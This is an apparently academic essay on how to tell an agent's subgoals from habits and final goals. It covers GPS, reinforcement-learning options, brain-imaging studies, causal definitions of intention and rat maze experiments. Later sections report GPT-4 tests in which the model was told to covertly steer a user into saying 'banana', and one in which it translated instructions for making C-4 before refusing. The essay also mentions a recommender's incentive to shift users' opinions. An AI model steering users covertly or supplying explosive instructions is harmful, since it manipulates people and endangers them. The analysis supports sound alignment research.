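Marvin Minsky, in *Intentions and Goals*, used GPS as a model of what it is to have a goal. On his account, a system has a goal if it has a description of a future situation and keeps applying methods for reducing the differences between that situation and the present. He says every difference the system needs to reduce becomes a subgoal. That is nearly right, but GPS can detect a difference without trying to reduce it. In one proof, it had to turn an "if-then" formula into an "or" formula. The first rule it found only worked on formulas that already had an "or", so applying the rule meant first solving the same problem. GPS rejected that goal because it was no easier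 than the original, and tried another rule, which worked.

On the counterfactual test, GPS's behavior depends on when the door is opened. If the door is open from the start, the comparison in line 5 finds nothing wrong and the key never becomes a goal. If someone opens the door after GPS has set up the goal of having the key, GPS would fetch the key anyway, because the 1959 design works on a goal until it succeeds or runs out of methods, without checking whether the goal above still needs it. An experimenter who saw only this second case would probably mistake fetching the key for a habit or a final goal.

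Robustness depends on how GPS is connected to the world. If a robot carries out the finished solution as a fixed list of moves, it will fail if someone moves the key, even though getting the key was a subgoal when GPS solved the problem. If the robot instead updates the description as it goes, the next comparison shows the key in a different corner, and GPS sets up the goal of going there. A subgoal used in planning can therefore be missing from the execution.

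GPS can also pursue subgoals that it can't reach. Difference reduction by itself cannot plan several steps ahead, which Minsky considered a severe limitation. Newell and colleagues partly remedied this by having GPS drop some details from a problem, solve the simpler version and use that solution as a plan for the original problem. Sometimes the plan can't be followed once the details are restored. In their example, GPS tried one such plan, failed, and moved on to another.

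A list of the situations a system passes through doesn't show which of them were subgoals. *G.P.S. (continued)* (Rapaport, 2001) reproduces such a list for GPS solving a classic puzzle in which a monkey has to push a box under some bananas and climb on it. In the third situation, both the monkey and the box are under the bananas. Anyone who knows the puzzle will guess that the subgoal was to get the box there and that the monkey was there because it was pushing, but that guess comes from knowing what the box is for.

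### Options and subgoal rewards

GPS works out its subgoals by reasoning about operators. Designers can also give subgoals to agents that learn by reinforcement. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, proposed the *option*, a course of action that can last for many moves and has three parts:

- a start set *I*, the situations in which the agent may begin the option
- a policy *π*, which gives the probability of each action in each situation
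- a stopping condition *β*, which gives the probability that the option ends in each situation it reaches.

An option for opening doors, for example, might start wherever there is a door. Its policy would reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option would stop when the door was open.

Options don't need subgoals. A single move counts as an option that always lasts one step, and some options just time out. Sutton and colleagues add the subgoal separately, as a number *g*(*s*) that says how desirable it is for the option to end in situation *s*. The agent then learns the policy that maximises the expected value of

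*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + … + *γ*ᵏ⁻¹*r*ₖ + *γ*ᵏ*g*(*s*ₖ),

where *k* is the number of moves the option takes, the *r*'s are the ordinary rewards along the way, and *γ* is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

One test of this used a grid of rooms joined by hallways, where each option was for leaving a room by a particular hallway. The target hallway had a value of 1, and the room's other hallway and everywhere outside the room had a value of 0. There were no ordinary rewards, and *γ* was 0.9. If every move went as intended, a square five moves from the target would have a value of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and a square four moves away would have a value of about 0.66, so the agent can learn to approach the hallway without any outside reward.

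Only *g* identifies which hallway is the subgoal, because the stopping condition is met in both. Once training is over, the agent can run on the policy and the stopping condition alone. If we then deleted *g*, the agent would still go to the same hallway, but it could no longer learn a new route there if the old one were blocked. A trained agent may therefore contain less of its subgoal than the training process did.

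Reaching a hallway also served no further purpose while the agent was learning to do it, because the agent moved at random and the grid had no overall goal. It becomes a subgoal when a higher-level policy picks that option because it leads to reward elsewhere. The same trained routine could serve a subgoal in one agent and a final goal in another, so examining the routine alone would not show which one it serves.

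An ordinary option, like a goal in GPS, runs to completion, so an agent on its way to the key would keep going even if someone opened the door. Sutton and colleagues also describe agents that can interrupt an option. According to lecture slides by Hanna, a computer scientist, such an agent drops an option early if another has a higher predicted value, and a theorem guarantees that this improves performance. This agent can stop going for the key once it sees the open door, so it passes the test and the first agent doesn't, although both have the same subgoal and training.

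### Bottlenecks

Sutton and colleagues assumed that someone supplies the subgoals. Other researchers have tried to find them automatically. One idea is to look for *bottlenecks*, states that most successful paths cross. In 2001, Amy McGovern and Andrew Barto looked for states that an agent visits often on successful runs but not on failed ones. Others looked for states that link densely connected regions, as a doorway links two rooms.

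These methods find good candidates for subgoals, but a bottleneck is a property of the task, so an agent can pass through one without pursuing it. You can find the doorway from a floor plan before any agent exists. An agent that wanders at random and a robot that repeats a fixed list of moves both have to cross the doorway to reach the next room, though neither is trying to get to it.

A subgoal can also be a state that is not a bottleneck. If someone knocks a second gap in the wall, the doorway immediately stops being a bottleneck, but an agent trained with a reward for reaching it may keep heading there until it learns better. A designer can also assign a subgoal value to any square on the grid, including one that no sensible path crosses.

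Watching an agent do its usual task may not reveal whether it has explicit subgoals. Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues (2011), in *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, point out that any policy built from subroutines has an equivalent "flat" policy, which chooses each move directly, provided that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. A flat agent that has learned the best move in every situation could fetch the key from any corner and ignore it when the door is open. It seems too strict to deny that this agent pursues the key, even though it has no separate target for the key. Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues designed their experiment to detect a separate target in people.

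### The delivery task

Participants played a video game in which they drove a truck to a package and then delivered it to a house. They steered with a joystick, and the truck turned to face a random direction after each move, so every move took some effort. During some trips, the package jumped to a new place before the truck reached it.

Reinforcement learning depends on *prediction errors*, the differences between how well things are going and how well the learner expected them to go. A flat learner has prediction errors only about the delivery, while a learner with a separate subgoal also has them about reaching the package. The experimenters isolated the second kind by making the package jump to places that changed its distance from the truck but kept the total journey the same length. Those places lie on an ellipse with the truck and the house at its foci.

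Suppose the package is 8 moves from the truck and 9 from the house, and it jumps to a spot 14 moves from the truck and 3 from the house. The whole journey is 17 moves both before and after the jump. With a discount factor of 0.9, which the experimenters used in their simulations, the value of the delivery therefore stays at 0.9¹⁷, or about 0.17. But the value of reaching the package falls from 0.9⁸, about 0.43, to 0.9¹⁴, about 0.23, so only a learner with a separate value for reaching the package registers a drop.

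On other trips, used for comparison, the package jumped but stayed the same distance from the truck. Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues recorded electrical activity at the scalps of nine people, who made about 190 deliveries each. Jumps that put the package farther away produced a more negative voltage over the middle of the head than the comparison jumps did, much like the known response to disappointing news about a reward. They then scanned the brains of 30 other people using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen. The farther the package had moved from the truck, the more active the anterior cingulate cortex was, a region towards the front of the brain near the midline. This held after they controlled for how far the package had jumped. In a smaller scanning study of 14 people, jumps that brought the package closer raised activity in the right nucleus accumbens,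 an area that often responds to unexpected rewards.

If people valued picking up the package for itself, the package would be a small final goal, and even a flat learner would respond to the jumps. To test whether they did, the experimenters had 22 people choose between two packages at different distances. The choices depended strongly on the total journey, but the distance to the package had no detectable effect. Someone who valued the pick-up for itself should have preferred the nearer package when the totals were similar, so this is good evidence that these people wanted the package only for the sake of the delivery.

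A shift of attention could also explain the result, since people look towards a package that jumps. Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues reply that such shifts usually make the voltage more positive, and that activity in brain areas associated with them did not track the change in distance to the package.

Ribas-Fernandes, Shahnazian and colleagues (2018), in *Subgoal- and Goal-related Reward Prediction Errors in Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, later scanned 30 people while the package jumped closer. Activity in the same midline region rose again, even though the change was now for the better. The region therefore seems to register that the prospects for the subgoal have changed, but not whether they have improved. The earlier response in the nucleus accumbens did not recur. In a second experiment, with 40 people, the jumps changed both the distance to the package and the length of the total journey.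 The midline region responded to the change in the total journey but showed no response to the subgoal, perhaps because the larger goal drew people's attention, or perhaps because the experiment wasn't sensitive enough.

The ellipse also creates a problem, because when the total distance from truck to package to house is fixed, a package that moves away from the truck must move towards the house by the same amount. Ribas-Fernandes, Shahnazian and colleagues acknowledge that the region may be tracking the package's distance from the house. That would still involve treating the package as a separate part of the task, but it would not measure progress towards the package.

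Experiments with gambling games have also found responses to intermediate results, but not always in the same brain region. In *Electrophysiological responses of medial prefrontal cortex to feedback at different levels*, Shahnazian, Shulver and Holroyd (2018) had 25 people choose a casino and then two slot machines inside it. The machines awarded points, which affected whether the player won or lost ten cents. A scalp signal linked to prediction errors responded to the points but not to the money. An earlier fMRI study of a similar game, by Diuk and colleagues, found responses to both levels of feedback in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, but no response to the points in the midline region. Shahnazian and colleagues note that players may come to enjoy points for their own sake, as people do in video games, so that points are no longer only a means.

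Together, these experiments make it likely that people's brains respond separately to progress on a subgoal, but the location and meaning of the signal are still uncertain. The experiments also measured brain activity without changing it, so, as with a probe, the results don't show whether people use the signal to steer the truck.

### What the designs share

GPS, an agent with a trained option and a person delivering a package have four things in common. Each has a stored target: a description of having the key, a value attached to one hallway, or the knowledge that the package comes first. Each can test whether it has succeeded. Each can choose among means, even if that only means making different moves from different places, as the drivers had to whenever the truck turned. After reaching the target, each drops it and moves on to the goal it served.

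The carried 1 in the school method of addition has none of these. The heating system with a second controller comes closer, but it can act only by burning more or less gas.

It is easier to build a system that stops pursuing a target when it reaches it than one that stops when the target becomes useless. The 1959 version of GPS and an option without interruption do only the first, although their designers clearly gave them subgoals. So if an agent stops heading for a key because the door has opened, that is strong evidence that the key was a subgoal, but an agent that continues to the key may only lack a mechanism for abandoning subgoals early. The flat agent shows that a stored target isn't strictly necessary either, which matters for neural networks that may learn subgoals without anyone supplying them.

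## Causal definitions of an intended means

An agent that fetches a key to open a door would skip the trip if it already had the key. Ward and colleagues turned this observation into a definition of intention that anyone can apply by calculation, given a model of cause and effect and of the agent's values.

### Decisions, chances and utilities

These definitions use *structural causal influence models*, which contain three kinds of variable. A *decision variable* is something the agent chooses. A *utility variable* is a number the agent tries to maximize on average. Every other variable is a *chance variable*, whose value is a fixed function of its causes and of background factors that the model doesn't explain. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. If the second is a decision, the arrow means that the agent knows the first variable's value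 when it chooses.

The decision has no rule until the agent adopts a policy. With a policy in place, the background factors determine the value of every variable, so we can calculate the agent's expected utility. We can also force one variable to a chosen value, leave all the other rules unchanged, and recalculate the expected utility.

In the grid with the locked door, the agent decides whether to fetch the key or go straight for the goal. Its decision affects whether it has the key, which affects whether the door opens, which affects whether the agent reaches the goal. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 for fetching the key. Fetching the key also rings a bell, which doesn't affect anything else in the model.

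### Guaranteeing an outcome

Suppose the agent follows a policy *π*. On Ward and colleagues' definition, it intentionally causes an outcome if the outcome belongs to some set *Y* for which

EU(*π*) ≤ EU(*π′* with *Y* guaranteed)

and no smaller set will do. The terms mean the following:

- EU(*π*) is the expected utility of what the agent actually does.
- *π′* is some other policy that the agent could have followed.
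- "*Y* guaranteed" means that the outcomes in *Y* turn out as they would have under *π*, even though the agent follows *π′*. Everything else happens as *π′* makes it happen.

Here *π* is fetching the key and *π′* is going straight for the goal.

| Guaranteed | Fetching the key | Going straight | Inequality holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 0 | No |
| The bell rings | 0.9 | 0 | No |
| The agent has the key | 0.9 | 1 | Yes |
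| Both | 0.9 | 1 | Yes, but the key alone is enough |

So the agent intends to have the key, and the ringing is a side effect. The last row shows why the definition needs the clause about smaller sets. Without that clause, we could add the ringing, or anything else that happened on the way, to the set containing the key, and the definition would count all of it as intended.

Without the door, going straight is worth 1 and fetching the key is still worth 0.9. The inequality now holds without guaranteeing any outcome, so the smallest sufficient set is empty and the key is not a means. An agent with these values would not fetch the key. If it did, we would need another explanation, such as habit or a preference for keys that is missing from the model.

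The inequality requires "at least as good" rather than "better", which matters if the trip to fetch the key doesn't reduce the agent's utility. Fetching the key is then worth 1, and so is going straight with the key guaranteed. The agent still intends to have the key, because going straight without it would be worth nothing.

*Y* can contain several outcomes because people often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. In Ward and colleagues' example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 1 to her and the donation costs 1.5, so donating gives her a net value of 1.5. If she would get one benefit anyway, keeping her money would be worth only 1, so she would still donate. If she would get two anyway, keeping it would be worth 2, so she wouldn't. Any two benefits therefore form a smallest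 sufficient set, and she intends all three because each belongs to such a set. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter, but she doesn't intend that because it isn't in any of these sets.

The same rule separates outcomes that are reasons for an action from outcomes the agent merely welcomes. If a coin worth 0.05 lies next to the key, fetching the key yields 0.95, and going straight with the key guaranteed still yields 1. The coin therefore plays no part in the decision, although the agent likes having it. If the coin is worth 0.2, fetching the key yields 1.1, and the agent would go to the corner even if someone handed it the key. Going straight is then at least as good only if both the key and the coin are guaranteed, so the agent intends to get both.

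The guarantee in the definition can apply in some circumstances and not others. Suppose a video service wants its users to keep watching, and a user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. The service doesn't intend the "watching" that happens during sleep, since it would have happened whatever the service recommended. An earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner could give the opposite result, because it required an intended outcome to be the best one that could occur under the policy, and a sleeping user might be the best outcome.

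The model also represents what the agent believes. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, gets so nervous that he loses control of the car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's model the uncle and the pedestrian are two people, so he didn't intend to kill either of them in this way. Ward and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent intends an outcome, then its decision actually causes that outcome in the agent's own model.

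Davidson's climber loosens his grip because the thought of dropping the man on his rope unnerves him. Appealing to his beliefs doesn't resolve this case, since he knows who is on the rope. The definition classifies the drop as unintended only if the modeler doesn't count the loosening of his grip as a decision, and it gives no rule for making that choice.

### Incentives to control

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) had already proposed a related idea, the *instrumental control incentive*. Roughly, an agent has this incentive on a variable *X* if it would matter to the agent if its decision affected *X* differently while everything else stayed the same. Formally, for every optimal policy, there must be some alternative decision *d* such that giving *X* the value it would have had under *d* changes the agent's expected utility.

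In the key example, the agent expects 0.9 when it fetches the key. If it made the trip but ended up without the key, as if it had gone straight to the door, it would get −0.1, because it would incur the penalty for the trip and be unable to open the door. This differs from 0.9, so the agent has an incentive to control whether it has the key. If it made the trip and the bell stayed silent, it would still get 0.9, so it has no incentive to control the bell.

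This incentive depends on what the agent can affect. The agent would do better if the key had started next to the door, so the key's starting place has what decision theorists call value of control. But the agent cannot change where the key started, so it has no instrumental control incentive over the starting place.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on *X* only if a path leads from the decision through *X* to a utility, so one can often rule out such incentives from the arrows alone. Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change the opinions. If designers instead reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, the path through the changed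 opinions disappears.

Ward and colleagues show that intention has the same requirement. An agent can intend an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. Any diagram with such a path can be given numbers under which the agent intends the outcome, but the agent may not intend it under the actual numbers.

Intention and instrumental control incentives differ over unwelcome side effects. Suppose the bell wakes a guard, which lowers the agent's utility by 0.05. Fetching the key is now worth 0.85, and it would be worth 0.9 if the bell stayed silent, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the bell. But the agent doesn't intend the ringing, because guaranteeing that the bell rings would make going straight worth −0.05, which gives the agent no reason to go straight. Like Bratman's Strategic Bomber, the agent takes the effect into account and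 would be glad to avoid it. The definition of intention is therefore the right one for finding subgoals, while the incentive is right for finding everything an agent might be tempted to interfere with.

### Whether a computation can contain a means

When a machine adds 47 and 38, it computes the carried 1 before the answer. If we treat the answer as the machine's decision, no path leads from the decision to the carry. So under the path requirement, the machine can't intend the carry, however much the answer depends on it. The same goes for any activation that a network computes on the way to choosing an action.

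This seems to be the result we wanted. It separates steps from subgoals without a special rule about calculations, and it explains why the carry is necessary but not a subgoal.

But it depends on treating the answer as the decision. The pupil who writes the carry extra large and checks that it is still there chooses to write it, so we should model writing it as a decision too. If a correct sum is worth 1, writing the carry subtracts 0.1, and the pupil gets the sum wrong without it, then writing the carry is worth 0.9 and skipping it is worth 0. Skipping it is worth 1 if someone else has already written it. These values match those in the key example, so the pupil intends the carry. If the pupil can do the sum in their head, skipping the carry is worth 1 from the start, as in the key example when there is no door.

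*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) models thinking in this way. The agent can take ordinary actions, which affect the world, or thought actions, which change only its internal state. The paper proves that an optimal policy never takes a thought action. Suppose an agent thinks for three moves and then acts. With a discount factor of 0.9, the delay reduces the value of acting to 0.9³, or about 73%, of its original value. A policy that took the same action immediately would do better, and an optimal policy already specifies that action. So in this model a thought can be a means only for an agent that doesn't already have the right response to every situation. Ward and colleagues' definition can accommodate such agents because it compares what the agent did only with policies it could have followed. For a pupil who can't do the sum in their head, giving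 the right answer immediately isn't one of those policies.

We could also move the decision earlier, to the choice of a network's weights, so that every activation is downstream of it. Training gave the network weights that compute the carry because those weights produce correct answers, and if the carry were guaranteed, weights that didn't compute it might do as well. On this model the carry is a means for the training process, not for the trained network. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' definition at a similar level, counting an outcome as intended if causing it is the reason an algorithm has the structure it has.

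Once we have chosen whose decision to model, the definition gives a substantive result: nothing upstream of that decision can be a means. But it doesn't determine which decision to model, and this is a limitation. The choice is easy for a robot in a grid, but a network may be comparing several plans in its middle layers, and whether any of that processing amounts to a decision is most of what we wanted to know.

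### Finding the decisions

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions came to have different effects. A rock that is just the right size to block a pipe fails this test, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set a different price if it learned that its customers had changed, so it counts as an agent.

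Their main example is a mouse on three squares in a row. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips on ice and goes the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time and choosing left gets it 30% of the time, so the mouse chooses right. If the cheese is usually on the left, a mouse that has had time to learn this chooses left. It also chooses left if the cheese is usually on the right but the ice makes the mouse slip most of the time, because choosing left then usually takes it to the right.

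The test can also tell a means from a final goal, unlike Ward and colleagues' definition. In the grid, guaranteeing that the agent reaches the goal satisfies their inequality just as guaranteeing the key does, so by their definition the agent intends both. Kenton and colleagues would cut the link between the means and the final goal. Suppose the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only for the sake of the cheese. Likewise, we could make keys useless for opening doors, let the agent learn this, and then change how keys can be obtained. The agent would adapt to that change only if it wanted keys for their own sake.

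The test excludes some systems that seem to pursue things. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. The thermostat therefore isn't an agent, but the thermostat together with its designer is, because a designer who knew about the rewiring would have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most policies trained by reinforcement learning, because a trained policy is fixed and would need retraining to respond differently if the world worked differently. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

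By this definition, the carry is fairly clearly not an intended means, because the early layers of a trained network compute the same thing even if we change what the later layers do with their output. The same change during training would have affected what the early layers learned to compute. Written notes may be an intended means. If a system stops taking notes when we tell it that they will be deleted before it can read them, that is evidence that it took them in order to use them.

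The result still depends on which variables the model includes. If a model leaves out what an agent ultimately values, Kenton and colleagues' method labels the causes of it as the agent's final goals. For example, if the model of the grid omits the door and the goal square, the method labels the key as a final goal.

A diagram that puts the decisions in the wrong place can also hide an incentive. Many reinforcement learning systems combine an *actor*, which chooses actions, with a *critic*, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. One natural diagram treats only the critic as making decisions. That diagram shows no incentive to influence the state of the world or the reward, even though the system works to influence both. Kenton and colleagues' method identifies the actor and the critic as separate agents with different aims. A coarser diagram that merges them into one agent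 shows the missing incentive.

### Reading intentions from behaviour

To apply Ward and colleagues' first definition, we need to know what an agent believes and values. We usually don't know this about AI systems, so they added a behavioural version, which keeps the clause about smaller sets but replaces the inequality with an observable change. An agent intends an outcome if it would adopt a different policy once that outcome was guaranteed. An agent that goes straight for the goal when we hand it the key intended to get the key. If it fetches the key as before when we ring the bell for it, it didn't intend the ringing.

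They prove that the two versions agree under two assumptions. The first is that the agent is *robustly optimal*, meaning that it chooses a policy with the highest expected utility under every change we might make. The second is that it departs from the alternative policy only when doing so gives it strictly more utility.

The proof starts from the fact that guaranteeing what the agent's policy would have produced anyway doesn't change how well that policy does. So if an optimal agent switches to another policy once *Y* is guaranteed, the other policy must now be at least as good, and the inequality holds. Conversely, suppose the inequality holds. If the other policy is now better, an optimal agent has to switch, and if the two are equally good, the second assumption makes it switch. Without that assumption, an agent that loses nothing by fetching the key might fetch it even when it has been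 given one, and we would wrongly conclude that it hadn't wanted the key for the door.

Real systems can violate the first assumption in ways that hide their subgoals. For example, the 1959 version of the General Problem Solver would fetch the key even after someone had opened the door. The assumption is also awkward for systems that think, because an optimal agent in the model of thinking above would never think.

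Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural definition on a video-game agent trained to collect coins and on the language model GPT-4. A user who feared a heart attack asked GPT-4 whether to chew some aspirin, and it told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues took this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

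In another demonstration, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". When the user asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user suggested a banana unprompted, it agreed and stopped hinting, but if the user suggested an apple, it kept hinting at bananas. GPT-4 was then told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It hinted at a fruit that monkeys like, and once the user had said "monkey", it tried to get them to say "banana".

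These are single conversations, and Ward and colleagues judged for themselves whether an answer had meaningfully changed. The apple makes the breakfast case fairly convincing, because it shows that GPT-4 wasn't just responding to the mention of any fruit. The monkey case is weaker because the instructions had already said that "monkey" came first, and GPT-4 moved on only after getting what it had asked for. A more informative test would have had the user mention monkeys at the start to see whether GPT-4 skipped that stage.

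Ward and colleagues also report a case that shows how the test can give a wrong result. A user asked GPT-4 to translate some French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Its behaviour changed once the outcome was guaranteed, so by the definition it had intended the user to learn how to make explosives.

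Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, much as Louis didn't recognise his uncle. Or it may have recognised their purpose all along, and the explicit mention led it to prioritise being harmless over being helpful. In that case, they allow that it may have intended to instruct the user after all. I think a reader is more likely to assume the first explanation, but we can't tell from the conversation which is right.

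The added sentence both guaranteed the outcome and revealed to GPT-4 what the text was about. A control could separate these effects by having the user mention C-4 but say that they don't know how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the mention of C-4 would explain the refusal, since there would be no guarantee.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why such cases are hard to settle. We can be fairly sure that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, and use that to infer its beliefs from its behaviour. With a language model, we are often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs, so several combinations can fit the same behaviour. If the model only talks, we also have no separate actions to compare with its words. The paper suggests that models which act, such as coding agents, may be easier to interpret.

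### Measuring goal-directedness

The definitions so far are binary. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of degree, based on Dennett's intentional stance. It measures how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that the system has a given goal.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Someone who assumed nothing about the mouse would give each direction a probability of one half. Someone who assumed that it wanted cheese would predict that it favours the better option, and could adjust how strongly it does so to fit its behaviour as well as possible. The best fit here is a probability of 0.8. The measure is the average improvement in the logarithm of the probability given to what the mouse does:

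(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. The score is also 0 if the mouse can't affect whether it gets cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse searching a maze with no cheese in it. That mouse would score 0, so the measure doesn't detect a goal that the system has no chance of reaching.

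One of MacDermott and colleagues' theorems applies to subgoals. Suppose that a decision affects a final outcome only through certain intermediate states, and that anyone who knew those states would learn nothing more about the outcome from knowing the decision. Then the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate states as for the final outcome. This makes goals easier to detect, because an agent with plans for next week must already show some direction tomorrow. But we can't tell from a high score for an intermediate state whether the agent wants that state for its own sake. For that we need something like Kenton and colleagues' method of cutting the link between the intermediate state and the outcome.

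The score also depends on which variables we measure. Any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for pursuing its own actions if we allow goals like "do exactly this". MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe the score as the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and warn that a low score may just mean that we measured the wrong variables.

### What behaviour leaves open

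Even with a perfect record of an agent's behaviour, we may be unable to predict what it would do if circumstances changed. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* for agents that choose what is best according to an internal model of the world and correctly predict the effects of their choices in the environment where we have observed them.

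They imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure also affects whether patients recover, and the AI has learned exactly how often patients at each blood pressure recover on each treatment. Some patients then start taking a second drug that holds blood pressure at one particular level. Which treatment will the AI choose for them?

Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that match all the data equally well. In one, 80% of these patients will recover on B and 20% on A; in the other, 40% will recover on B and 80% on A. The models can differ because only two fifths of the original patients had that blood pressure naturally, and the data show how those patients respond but not how the others would if a drug brought them to the same level. So an AI with the first model will choose B and an AI with the second will choose A, though nothing in their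 past behaviour distinguishes them.

The limits are sometimes less severe. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when we can rule out at least one choice in advance, and it is easier to meet if the new circumstances were common in the old data. If we know only that something about the environment has changed, and not how, we can't rule out any choice. Their results also assume that we can observe the utility the agent is maximising. If the agent has learned to pursue a substitute, and we don't know how the substitute relates to what we observe, we can't rule out any choice from its past behaviour. If we know that the two usually go together, its past behaviour still constrains our predictions, but less tightly.

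The same problem arises in the grid. One agent believes that the key opens the door, while another believes that a hidden switch under the key opens it and picks up the key only to reach the switch. On ordinary runs, both walk to the corner, pick up the key and go through the door, so we can't tell them apart however many of these runs we watch. If we move the key to another corner and leave the switch where it was, the first agent follows the key and the second goes to the old corner. Bellot and colleagues' theorems limit what we can infer about a change we haven't tried, but we can still try it, and the theorems also show that observing an agent in several altered environments narrows the range of internal models it could have.

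## Experiments that block the route, supply the result or remove the need

Suppose an agent regularly fetches a key that opens a locked door. To find out why, an experimenter can change the situation in the four ways listed below. What the agent does next should depend on whether it fetches the key out of habit (or as one move in a fixed list), as a subgoal, or as a final goal.

| Change | Habit or fixed step | Subgoal | Final goal |
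|---|---|---|---|
| Block the usual route to the key | Repeats the old moves or stalls | Looks for another route | Looks for another route |
| Supply the key in advance | Goes to the key's usual corner anyway | Goes straight to the door | Stops, unless it wants more keys |
| Remove the need by opening the door | Fetches the key anyway | Ignores the key | Fetches the key anyway |
| Recreate the need in a new maze | Fetches the key only if the old cues are there | Fetches the key again | Fetches the key, with or without a locked door |

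None of these changes can identify a subgoal on its own. Only a subgoal should survive a blocked route and also lapse once it is no longer needed. If an agent finds a new way to the key after somebody blocks its route, this suggests that getting the key is a subgoal, but the agent may instead want the key for its own sake. Continuing to pursue the key after somebody opens the door is evidence against a subgoal.

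An agent that ignores the key when the door is open may have lost track of the key, or the open door may have distracted it. Neither explanation is very plausible if the agent fetches a key again when it meets a locked door in the new maze.

All of this assumes an agent that notices the change and can act on it, which rules out the 1959 General Problem Solver. (Ward and colleagues' definition of intention makes the second row exact, but only for agents that always choose what is best.)

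### Detours

In the 1940s, many psychologists held that a rat in a maze learns only responses to stimuli, such as turning left at a certain corner. Edward Tolman thought that rats learn where the food is. In *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) admitted that his theory had become hard to tell apart from its rivals. Under its definition, in effect, a hungry rat expects food at a place if it runs down the path on which it learned to find food there. A rat that only had a habit of running down that path would meet this definition. Under their new definition, the rat expects food at the place if, when the experimenter blocks the path and offers several others, it takes the one that points straight there.

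Fifty-six hungry rats learned to cross a round table, run through a walled alley on the far side, and follow a path that turned left, then right, then right again, to a box of food. After each rat had made the trip five times, the experimenters blocked the alley, removed the path beyond it and set out a fan of new paths around the table, 12 of them long enough to compare. Three rats never chose a path, and 19 of the other 53 took the one that ended four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been. Random choice among the 12 would have sent four or five rats there. Only 9% took the two paths closest to the old one, so few of the rats were just repeating the movement they had practised.

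However, the only lamp in the room stood six inches behind the food box, so the rats may have been running towards the light. Tolman and colleagues replied that the light looked much the same from the two neighbouring paths, which only five rats took. This does little to rule out the light explanation, because a rat heading for the lamp would also take the one path that led to it.

The training route is another problem because its last two turns were to the right and the food was to the right of the alley, so a rat that had merely learned to favour the right would tend to go the correct way. Nine rats took the path farthest to the right, which fits this explanation. Tolman and colleagues, however, thought these rats might have gone farther round if there had been more paths on that side. When later experimenters balanced left and right turns in training and made the last turn a left, the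 rats showed no tendency to go right. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, a review in Korean, notes that textbooks leave out the later studies, so readers easily take the 1946 result as final.

Even a clear detour result would rule out only habit as an explanation. A rat that finds a new way to the food box may want the food, or it may just like being in the box. To tell which, the experimenter has to change how much the rat values the food.

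### Making the outcome worthless

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind free. They then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had earned, and others an aversion to the free food. In a later test, where pressing the lever produced nothing, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others. Further tests showed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong, so simply having an aversion can't explain the difference. The rats seem to have been pressing to get the particular food they had earned.

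It matters that the lever produced nothing. If pressing had still brought the food, a rat could have learned during the test that pressing leads to something unpleasant, and stopped for that reason. In *Stimulus control of habits*, when no pellets came, rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed as much as rats without one, as expected if pressing was a habit. When the pellets came again, the rats with the aversion pressed less, so a test with pellets alone would not have revealed the habit.

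Experimenters can also make food less attractive by letting an animal fill up on it. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice drank one of two flavours for 45 minutes before the test. Those with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for than after drinking the other. Because fullness wears off, the experimenters could test every mouse after each flavour.

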